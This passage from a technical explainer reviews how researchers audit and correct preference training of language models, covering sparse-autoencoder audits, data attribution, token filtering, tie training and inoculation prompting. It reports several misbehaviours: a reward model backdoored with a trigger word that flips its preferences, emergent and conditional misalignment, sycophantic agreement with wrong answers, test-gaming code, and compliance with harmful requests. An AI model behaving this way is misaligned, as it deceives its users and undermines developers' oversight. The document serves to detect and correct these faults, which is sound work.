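GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time and never differed by more than two points. Most of the 100 features with the most extreme scores received ratings near 5, while ratings for 100 random features were spread across the scale.

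An auditor still has to read examples, as the top feature shows. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means it is more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to refusals that name the harm, or the description may be wrong.

This score also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the reward, because a reward model can represent a difference between two responses and give it no weight. An auditor can test for an effect by suppressing the feature and scoring the same responses again. Shi and colleagues mainly use their scores to choose which preference pairs to clean.

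### Preferences that flip

A reward model should rank two responses the same way after a change that doesn't affect their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, examines cases where the ranking flips instead. The changes include rewording both responses and adding phrases that comment on a response without altering its content. The project tests four reward models, one of which was trained on deliberately corrupted data so that a trigger word reverses its preferences. All the tests use pairs that a model ranked correctly before the change and wrongly after it, so the results don't show how common such flips are.

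The detection method runs both responses through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes the difference between them on each feature, and trains a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier was right 92 to 95 percent of the time for reworded pairs. With the model's ordinary activations instead of SAE features, it was right only 51 to 56 percent of the time, close to chance. But GPT-4o did the rewording, so the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. Testing it on rewordings that did not flip the preference would show whether it is.

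The project repairs the rankings by adding a correction to each score, leaving the reward model unchanged. The correction is a weighted sum of the SAE features, and it is trained to restore the right order on altered pairs and to stay near zero on the originals. It fixed 81 to 100 percent of the flips caused by added phrases, but only 21 to 82 percent of those caused by rewording. The models had ranked all the original pairs correctly before the correction, and ranked 85 to 100 percent of them correctly after it.

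A cruder method suppresses the features that the alterations activate most. It fixed 95 percent of the flips caused by the trigger word on the harmlessness data, while the learned correction fixed 21 percent. But it did much more damage elsewhere. With the settings for reworded harmlessness pairs, suppression lowered one model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6, while the learned correction left it at 83.0. Both methods learn from examples of altered pairs, so an auditor has to know what kind of weakness to look for.

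### What a policy relies on

A policy has no score to split into terms. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, therefore trained a stand-in that is easier to read. They froze a language model and added a small adapter that can only raise or lower SAE features at one layer. Whatever the adapter learns takes the form of changes to features that already have descriptions. For each token with activation $h$, the adapter computes

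$$v = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u| - \tau,\, 0), \qquad u = W_a h + b_a$$

and the SAE's decoder turns $v$ into a correction to $h$. Each entry of $v$ belongs to one feature. A positive entry strengthens the feature, a negative one weakens it, and the threshold $\tau$ sets small entries to zero. The method's name is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, but the training uses SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model and no KL penalty.

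Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters for two Gemma-2 models on UltraFeedback. Another language model then sorted the SAE features into groups based on their descriptions. The "style" group covered features such as punctuation, lists and headings, and the "alignment" group covered ethics, safety, honesty, flattery and refusal. To test causation, Ferrao and colleagues zeroed the adapter's changes to one group of features, left its other changes in place, and measured how much the preference loss rose.

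| Model | Loss with all changes | Without alignment changes | Without style changes | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

Removing the style changes did far more harm in both models. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model. For the larger model, the main text gives a ratio of nearly 6, an appendix gives 4.8, and the losses in the table give about 5.5. If every feature wrongly sorted into either group had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

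The sorting is a weak point, though. One of the researchers labelled 300 descriptions by hand for each group and each model. In the sample for the larger model's style features, the automatic classifier found only 23 of the 67 that the researcher marked. The comparison also leaves out features for facts, mathematics and most other subject matter, which belong to neither group, so it can't show that style matters more than content. It also doesn't isolate honesty, which is only one part of the alignment group.

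The test shows what one adapter relies on, which may differ from what is needed to fit the preference data. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change style features, the larger model's loss was 2.62, almost as low as before, but the smaller model's fell only to 3.90. So the larger model could meet most of the preference objective without changing style features, but it used them when they were available.

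The adapters also wrote very poor text. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 75.7 percent to zero. Blocking the style features raised the win rate only to 5.6 percent. The same model scored 77.8 percent on GSM8K after ordinary SimPO training, so the adapter does not represent ordinary training well. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reduce the loss on UltraFeedback through style, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training works the same way. To test that, an auditor has to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the SFT model, as Bhalla and colleagues did for Dolci.

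### Tracing a habit to its examples

Once an auditor has found an unwanted behavior in a policy, they need to find the training examples responsible. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT model almost always refused them.

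The method needs the preference data and both models. It describes the habit and each training pair as directions in the SFT model's activations:

$$v_{\text{habit}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d, y_w) - \bar a(p_d, y_l)$$

Here $r_0$ is the SFT model's response to prompt $p$, $r_1$ is the DPO model's response, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over the response's tokens. The second direction is defined the same way for training pair $d$, using its prompt $p_d$ and its chosen and rejected responses. The method ranks pairs by the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

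Xiao and Aranguri averaged the habit's direction over 150 prompts, then checked it by adding it to the SFT model's activations. Compliance rose from 0 to 29 percent on harmful requests with a formatting instruction but hardly changed on those without one, so the direction represents more than general harmfulness.

Nobody knows all the responsible pairs among the 378,341 in the dataset, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The table shows the share of harmful responses on 120 other prompts, which was 7.63 percent with the original data.

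| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By the habit's direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The gradient method estimates how training on each pair would affect the habit. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the gradient method and the toxicity ratings both did better than the direction. The direction did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, or 8 percent of the dataset. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the direction, compared with $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity ratings.

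These results don't show how many of the 30,000 pairs caused the habit. Removing pairs at random resulted in rates from 6.67 to 8.18 percent, so small differences between methods may be noise. Switching random labels lowered the rate to 4.96 percent, so part of the gain from switching does not depend on the ranking. Switching 30,000 labels also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5 percent to between 68 and 70 percent, regardless of the ranking, while removing pairs did not.

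The ranking also showed that some of the 20 models behind OLMo 2's preference data had written far more than their share of the chosen responses in the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair from the top four models reduced harmful responses to 2.33 percent. A variant that compares each pair with the 150 directions separately and keeps the best match reduced them to 1.17 percent. Xiao and Aranguri tested only this one habit by retraining. The same directions can also reveal unexpected habits. Clustering prompts and pairs revealed bold section titles and longer replies to greetings.

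Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, worked with SFT examples instead of preference pairs. Their starting point is the influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The usual version measures the effect on one particular response, and it often picks out examples that merely share words with that response. *Concept Influence* measures the effect on a concept's direction $v$:

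$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f_v(x)$ is the activation along $v$ on a test input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Up to a sign, the result estimates how much training on $z$ would strengthen the concept.

Two shortcuts avoid these gradients. The first subtracts the activation of the model's own response from that of the training response to the same prompt, then projects the difference onto $v$. This difference closely resembles the direction that Xiao and Aranguri compute for a preference pair. The second projects the training response's activation alone. On 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the first shortcut 142 and the second 57. The full method also needs an estimate of $H^{-1}$, and the time for that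 estimate is not included.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets that each mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or wrong mathematics. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on other subjects too. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones and trained again, which substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. The full method did best overall. The shortcuts did well when the bad examples resembled the test prompts, as in the medical data. On the mathematics data, the faster shortcut sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples.

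On a real SFT dataset, the fastest method did best. Training on the 5 percent of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset. A language model's rating of how "evil" the responses were fell from 2.3 to 0.8, but the scale runs to 100, so there was little harm to remove.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, look for habits that come from how developers assemble training data. Each dataset, or "chunk", teaches a particular behaviour but can also link it to an irrelevant pattern. For example, a model may reject a true fact because of the format of the question. Their tool SURF finds such behaviours from a model's responses alone, and TURF traces them to the data. The researchers applied the tools to models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and to the open Tülu 3 models. An outside auditor can search any of these models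 for odd behaviour, but can trace it only where the training data are public.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor can use.

| What the auditor has | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Only a reward model's scores | Rewrite responses twice and compare the scores |
| A reward model's weights and some preference pairs | Rank SAE features as Shi and colleagues do, then suppress the top ones and score again |
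| Preference pairs and the means to train a new reward model | Build the reward from SAE features, as Zhang and colleagues do |
| Only a policy's responses | Search for odd behaviour with a tool such as SURF |
| Preference pairs, the SFT model and the trained policy | Rank the pairs by the habit's direction |
| SFT examples and the model's weights | Use the fast projection, with *Concept Influence* for examples unlike the test prompts |

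If the auditor can read or remove only a few thousand pairs, a language model's ratings are probably better than a direction for choosing them. Whichever ranking the auditor uses, they should also train a model with the same number of random pairs removed, to see how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right pairs.

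## How to change the training examples or the prompt

Suppose the prompt about ice had asked for headings and bold text. We wouldn't then take the formatted answer's win as evidence that people like formatting in general, because the request explains the win. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Once one cause accounts for an observation, there is less reason to believe in another. Bhalla and colleagues apply this idea to preference training. If something else accounts for a concept during training, nothing pushes the policy to learn it.

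In the formula for the best policy, an unwanted concept $u$ that accompanies the preferred label contributes a term $\frac{1}{\beta}\log c_u(x,y)$. Explaining the concept away means cancelling that term, which a developer can do by changing the training examples, the prompt, the model's activations or the reward. Changing the examples or the prompt needs the least new training code.

### Dropping whole pairs

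Pair filtering removes the pairs whose label the concept explains best. The developer scores both responses with a classifier for the concept, such as a probe or an SAE feature, and takes the difference:

$$e_i = s_u(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_u(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

A large positive $e_i$ means the chosen response in pair $i$ shows much more of the concept than the rejected one. The developer sorts the pairs by $e_i$, drops some fraction with the highest values, and trains on the rest.

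The main choice is how many pairs to drop. Suppose the two responses differ in their use of bold text in 1,000 pairs, and the chosen one has more of it in 700. Dropping 400 of those 700 leaves 300 pairs on each side, so bold text no longer predicts the label. Dropping all 700 would leave only pairs in which the plainer response wins, and training would teach the policy to avoid bold text. The fraction to drop equals the concept's change in win rate, which is 40 points here. In LMArena, formatting adds 19 points to the win rate and is active in 45 percent of pairs, so the filter would drop about 19 percent of those pairs, or 9 percent of the dataset.

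Dropping the most extreme bold-winning pairs first can leave the data favoring plain text, even when bold and plain responses win equally often. The 300 remaining bold winners would have only slightly more bold text than their rivals, while some of the 300 plain winners would still have far less. A developer should therefore repeat the regression from the data audit after each cut and stop when the concept's coefficient is close to zero.

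Removing more pairs also brings diminishing returns. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment on OLMo 2, most of the improvement came from removing the first 3 percent of the pairs. Dropping a pair also removes anything else the policy could have learned from it. If the preferred answer is both bold and more accurate, the policy loses an example of a more accurate answer being preferred.

Filtering typically fails because the policy still learns the concept from examples that the filter missed or from related ones. Bhalla and colleagues used a regular expression, a pattern that matches specific text, to remove Dolci's pairs about questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suggest that similar pairs that remained strengthened this tendency, which the model already had after SFT. The regular expression may also have missed some stories, since a writer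 can describe the same scene in different words.

### Masking tokens

When only a few tokens of a response express the unwanted concept, dropping the whole pair wastes the rest. Token filtering keeps the response but prevents the model from learning to produce those tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to limit what models learned about it while preserving related subjects such as biology.

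They compared two versions. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text but omits them from the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t (1 - k_t)\, \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

where $k_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. The model reads the medical words as context but gets no training in predicting them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps the text coherent, while removal hides more.

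Either version needs a label for every token, which nobody could supply by hand. Rathi and Radford took an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, had language models pick out the features that concern medicine, and kept the 600 that passed a quality check. They labelled a token as medical if two or more of these features were at least four standard deviations more active on it than usual. They then added any neighbouring token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified, so the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Running a model that large over all the pretraining text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a probe on a much smaller network. The probe reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents.

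Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens removed. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30. This gap in computation grew with model size, but it doesn't measure how much less medicine the filtered models knew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

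The missing knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. An attacker who fine-tuned the largest models on medical text needed 13 times as many tokens to undo removal as to undo RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Undoing loss masking took only three times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

The main choice is the classifier's threshold. A lower threshold catches more medical tokens but also more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is sensitive to labelling errors, but that even a poor classifier can work with a lower threshold and enough pretraining.

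The same approach works in DPO because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A developer can leave the asterisks around bold words out of the sums for both the policy and the reference model, or delete them from the training responses. But preference training starts from a model that can already write bold text. Masking can keep training from making bold text more common, but it can't remove the ability, whereas filtering pretraining data can prevent the model from learning it.

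Token filtering works poorly when a concept isn't confined to particular tokens. Bhalla and colleagues found that it was among the best methods for formatting, which consists of identifiable symbols, but weaker than their other methods on planted traits such as cheerfulness and formality. Formality affects word choice and sentence structure throughout an answer, so masking every token that expresses it would leave little to train on.

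### Adding ties

Instead of removing examples, a developer can add some that contradict the unwanted lesson. A *tie* is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in the unwanted concept, such as the same explanation of ice with and without bold text. Each response is the winner half the time. If $m$ is the difference between their implicit rewards, the average loss on the tie is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

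which is smallest when $m$ is zero. The tie therefore penalises the policy for preferring either version.

A few pairs labeled as ties can distinguish between the three reward models from the earlier case, which fit the original labels equally well. For a tie between two equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of boldness, the loss is 0.69 for the model that rewards only accuracy, 0.81 for the one that weights accuracy and boldness equally, and 1.13 for the one that rewards only boldness.

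Collecting more preference data from the same source would not stop a model from learning spurious features, according to *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026). A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it varies with a real quality and receives some of the weight that quality should get. Both causes depend on how the pairs are distributed, which a larger sample does not change. The paper proves that ties reduce the reliance on spurious features, but only for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features. The related post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that the proof also needs a stability assumption.

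Some ties are more useful than others. If the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out how much each tie would help. They measure the policy's reliance on spurious features by a "spurious energy" $E$, the average squared contribution of those features to the difference in reward within a pair. Adding tie $j$ with a small weight lowers $E$ in proportion to its influence:

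$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between the tied responses, and $\nabla_s E$ is the gradient of the energy with respect to the weights on those features. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the original pairs resist a change in these weights. The $\tanh$ factor grows with the size of the reward difference $m_j$, and the last factor measures whether the tie pushes the weights in a useful direction. Some ties push them in the wrong direction and increase the reliance on spurious features.

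Computing the influence requires gradients and an estimate of $K_s$, which are expensive for a language model. Moya and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that ranks ties by the absolute size of $m_j$ alone. If the differences $d_j$ follow a suitable normal distribution, this is the best ranking on average among those that use only the reward differences. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a policy with DPO on the original pairs.
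2. Copy each chosen response and change only the unwanted concept, for example by deleting every emoji. The original and the copy form a candidate tie.
3. Compute the implicit reward of both versions under the trained policy and the reference model.
4. Keep the $k$ ties with the largest absolute differences, and pick the winner of each at random.
5. Train again from the starting model on the original pairs plus the selected ties.

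Moya and colleagues tested the selection on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age accompanied the better hotel in training. In the other, the safer of two responses usually contained more copies of an emoji. They measured accuracy on pairs with these correlations reversed. With 500 ties chosen by the shortcut, accuracy was 92.1 percent on hotels and 68.4 percent on emojis, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 percent for 500 ties picked at random. It took 300 chosen ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ones. The shortcut did about as well as the full influence calculation on hotels and better on emojis.

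These are large gains, but the correlations were planted and the researchers knew exactly what to change. The results don't show how to choose $k$ or how to make reliable ties from ordinary preference data. A rewrite that removes flattery may also make an answer colder or less clear, and labeling the two versions a tie would then teach the policy to ignore warmth or clarity. A comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised a related problem. If even careful judges can only assess how good answers look, tied answers will match in apparent rather than actual quality. The reply conceded that ties can't correct errors that remain after careful judgment, though they still reduce the weight on cruder signs of quality.

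### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt but not the responses. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains as usual, and omits the instruction when people use the model. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, each in a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message, where they found it did less harm to the model's abilities.

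Bhalla and colleagues derive its effect from log-likelihoods. Let $C_0$ be the ordinary context and $C_s$ the same context with the request added. The request changes the log-probability of a response under the reference model by

$$A_u(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of responses that the training data favour. In the ordinary context, the reward implicit in the data is $r_{\text{obs}} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$, up to a constant for each prompt. With the request in place, the reference model's probabilities change, and the reward becomes

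$$r_{\text{IP}} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)} = r_{\text{obs}} - \beta A_u(x,y)$$

again up to a constant. The request has subtracted its own effect from what the policy still has to learn.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers contain bold text, compared with 73 percent of the answers in the training data. With $\beta = 1$, the data reward bold text by one point. If a request for bold text raises the reference model's share to 73 percent, the model has nothing left to learn about bold text. If the request raises the share to 95 percent, the remaining reward for bold text is about −1.9, because the data contain less of it than the model would produce. If all of this negative reward carried over to ordinary prompts, the share there would fall from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

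The argument is weakest on whether the learned behavior carries over to prompts without the request. The derivation covers only what the policy learns while the request is present, and a network could learn to behave one way with the request and another way without it.

For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues add the same score to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \lambda\,[\,A_u(x,y_w) - A_u(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

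If the added term is 1 for a pair, the predicted preference starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the pair's effect on the update starts at about half its usual size. A developer can easily lose this term by only adding the request to the prompt and computing both the policy's and the reference model's probabilities with it. The effect of the request then cancels in $g$, and every pair again starts at 0.5. Anyone reporting that inoculation worked or failed with DPO should say which version they used.

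Both original papers used only supervised fine-tuning. In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered unrelated questions in English and still often used capitals, though less than without inoculation. In a replication, Qwen2.5-7B learned the capitals fully.

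The method also works when only some examples show the trait. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, an ordinary model used Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the request for Spanish only to the Spanish half, the model never used Spanish in their tests.

A more practical experiment looked at *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious on other subjects. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt accounted for the apparent malice but not the coding habit. The training prompt has to name the exact behaviour that the model should not learn.

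A control experiment supports this reading. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also reduced the misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors had no such effect. So a difference between the prompts in training and in use is not enough to produce the benefit.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of behaviour. To work out how to choose the instruction, they measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well it prevented the behaviour after training.

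| Unwanted behaviour | Model | What the training data contained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that only passes the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | Solutions with the expected answer written in | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurants by whether the review mentions ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | High ratings for all reviews that mention it, low for all others | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise for users who were always right | 0.57 |
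| Writing toxic replies | Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit comments | 0.69 |

The correlations suggest that developers can choose between instructions without a training run for each, by trying them on the untrained model and keeping those that produce the most of the behaviour. This is only a rough guide. It failed for Qwen-2-7B on the coding task because that model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the candidates changed its behaviour. Some of them still worked in training.

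The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement, so an auditor who has found "sycophancy" in a dataset has to decide whether the problem is praise or agreement before writing the prompt.

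Adding the instruction to examples without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly harm performance on the tasks themselves. This matters because in most real datasets, few examples show the behaviour. In the Reddit setting, though, the model became worse at following instructions.

A more serious limit is that misalignment can return under some system prompts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code could bring it back (their paper gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1 with varied system prompts. Inoculated models looked safe in the standard evaluation but gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, one of them benign. The models had apparently learned to be malicious in some contexts and not in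 others. Since nearly every product has a system prompt, a developer should test an inoculated model with the prompts it will run under and with others that resemble the inoculation prompt.

Bhalla and colleagues also had mixed results. Inoculation suppressed traits they had planted in Dolci, but it did not consistently help restore refusals of harmful requests.

### What withholding a lesson can't do

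Filtering can keep a preference dataset from teaching a concept, but it cannot teach the opposite or undo what the model learned earlier. If the SFT model already uses bold text in half of its answers, a perfect filter leaves the share at about half. Labelling two versions of an answer as tied has the same limit. The implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, so a policy that gives both versions equal reward keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for them. To reduce the behaviour, a developer must train on examples that favour the opposite, for instance by reversing labels, or change the reward.

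Filtering also depends on locating the concept in the data. If a concept wins in 52 percent of the pairs in which it differs, only 4 percent of those pairs need to be removed. But if each pair favours the concept very slightly, the classifier's errors can easily exceed the differences it has to detect, and the choice of pairs to remove will be close to random. Filtering therefore works much better for asterisks, or for a few hundred pairs on one odd subject, than for a mild preference for agreement spread over half the dataset.

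## Removing an unwanted trait when it is tied to others

A trait can become more common in training even if nothing rewards it. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of accurate answers but only 20 percent of wrong ones were bold, a reward for accuracy alone raised the share of bold answers from 50 to 64 percent. Removing a reward for bold text can't undo this rise, because there was no such reward.

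A developer could penalise bold text instead. The table shows the best policy under several rewards, with $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Accurate answers | Bold answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 50% | 50% |
| +1 for accuracy | 73% | 64% |
| +1 for accuracy, −0.57 for bold | 66% | 50% |
| +1.46 for accuracy, −0.78 for bold | 73% | 50% |

A penalty of 0.57 returns bold text to its old level but lowers accuracy by seven points, because most of the accurate answers use bold text and the penalty makes them less likely. To keep both figures at the desired levels, the developer also has to increase the reward for accuracy, which moves the policy further from the reference model. This requires a way to change the accuracy reward separately, which ordinary preference labels don't provide.

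Filtering pairs has a similar drawback. Suppose the preference pairs come from this reference model and the labels depend only on accuracy, through the Bradley-Terry formula. A bold answer still beats a plain one 64 percent of the time, so an audit would show a 28-point change in win rate for bold text. In 73 percent of those wins, the bold answer is accurate and the plain one is wrong. Dropping pairs that the bold answer wins until bold text no longer predicts the label would therefore mostly remove pairs that teach the model to be accurate.

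To check whether a policy has learned to favour bold text for its own sake, an auditor can measure how often it appears in accurate answers and, separately, in wrong ones. In the example, these rates stay at 80 and 20 percent because training only changed how often the model is right. Both would rise if some of the reward for accuracy had passed to bold text, an effect Moya and colleagues call leakage. Training on ties can reduce leakage, but it wouldn't lower the 64 percent, since the policy already gives the bold and plain versions of an answer the same reward.

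### Five formatting habits

Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove five habits that Llama-3.1-8B picked up from DPO on Dolci: bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. They targeted one habit in each training run, then measured all five by searching the model's answers to OLMES questions for the relevant symbols. For each habit they computed how much of the increase the intervention had undone:

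$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate after the intervention}}{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate after SFT}}$$

For example, if 20 percent of answers contain tables after SFT, 60 percent after ordinary DPO and 30 percent after the intervention, recovery is 75 percent. A value above 100 percent means tables are rarer than after SFT, and a negative value means they are more common than after ordinary DPO.

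The study compared five interventions: filtering whole pairs, filtering tokens, inoculation prompting, reward shaping (which subtracts the habit's score from the reward) and steering the activations during training. Regular expressions picked out the examples for pair filtering and inoculation. The other three interventions used difference-of-means directions, probes or SAE features, and steering could also use ReFT, a small trained module that edits activations. In all, the study covered 14 combinations of intervention and method for identifying the habit.

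Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall. They brought formatting close to its SFT level and mostly preserved accuracy on OLMES, though results varied widely with the detector. The score used for this ranking averages how far each habit fell when training targeted the *other* habits, so larger side effects raise it. A high score is therefore desirable for a developer who wants less formatting of every kind, but not for one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables.

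Bhalla and colleagues also measured the targeted habit separately and found that most methods strongly affected the other four. A linear probe trained to detect one habit mostly responded to formatting in general, so token filtering with that probe suppressed the other habits too. This happened even though each probe's training examples included one other habit as a negative. The probe for bold text, for instance, learned to distinguish it from em dashes, but its training examples did not include emoji or tables as negatives.

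The held-out tests of the detectors were unlikely to reveal this, because they compared responses showing the habit with neutral ones. The attention probes reached F1 scores between 0.87 and 1.00, but a detector that responds to any formatting could also score well. Before using a detector for bold text in training, a developer should run it on responses that contain emoji or tables but no bold text.

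Combining reward shaping with DPO can cause side effects even when the detector is perfect. Suppose the chosen answer has more bold text than the rejected one, and shaping accounts for this by adding one point to the pair's *margin*, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The factor that scales the pair's gradient then starts at about half its usual value, as with inoculation, so the policy learns less from everything in that pair, including emoji and accuracy. With enough training, the policy could still learn the other traits fully, but these models were trained for only one pass through the preference data.

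The recovery measure has weaknesses. If a habit appears in 1 percent of answers after SFT and 2 percent after DPO, a change of one percentage point counts as full recovery. The rates on OLMES questions may also differ from those in ordinary conversation. The SFT rate isn't always the right target, either. In the example above, full recovery for bold text would lower accuracy by seven points.

### Why SAE features were more selective

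Filtering and reward shaping changed the other habits less when they used SAE features than when they used other detectors, and also removed less formatting overall. Bhalla and colleagues attribute both results to *feature splitting*, in which an SAE represents one broad concept with several narrower features.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from its study of how SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B represent the first letter of a word. One SAE split words that begin with L between two features, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. A classifier that used both features did much better than one that used either alone.

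Bold text may split in the same way, perhaps into one feature for Markdown and another for LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics. The formatting study used only one SAE feature for each habit. Intervening on the Markdown feature would leave tables and emoji mostly unchanged, but it would miss bold text written in LaTeX.

Adding the obvious missing features may still leave gaps because of a related fault that Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*. One feature they studied fired on most words that begin with S (F1 of 0.81), but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included part of the S direction. Switching that feature off made the model much less able to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the S component from the feature.

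Absorption happens because the training objective rewards an SAE for using few features. The word "short" always begins with S, so the SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's unit for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and none of the Gemma SAEs matched a linear probe at recognising first letters.

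These experiments concern spelling, so they make the explanation for formatting plausible but don't confirm it. Alternatively, the SAE interventions may have been weaker. Suppose a probe lowers bold text by 40 points and emoji by 20, while an SAE feature lowers them by 20 and 10. The SAE feature has smaller side effects, but it is no more selective. To compare the two fairly, a developer would adjust their strengths until both lower bold text by the same amount, then measure the effect on emoji. Repeating the experiment with several bold-text features combined would test the splitting explanation directly. If that explanation is right, recovery should rise and the other habits should hardly change.

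### Four behaviours tied to particular prompts

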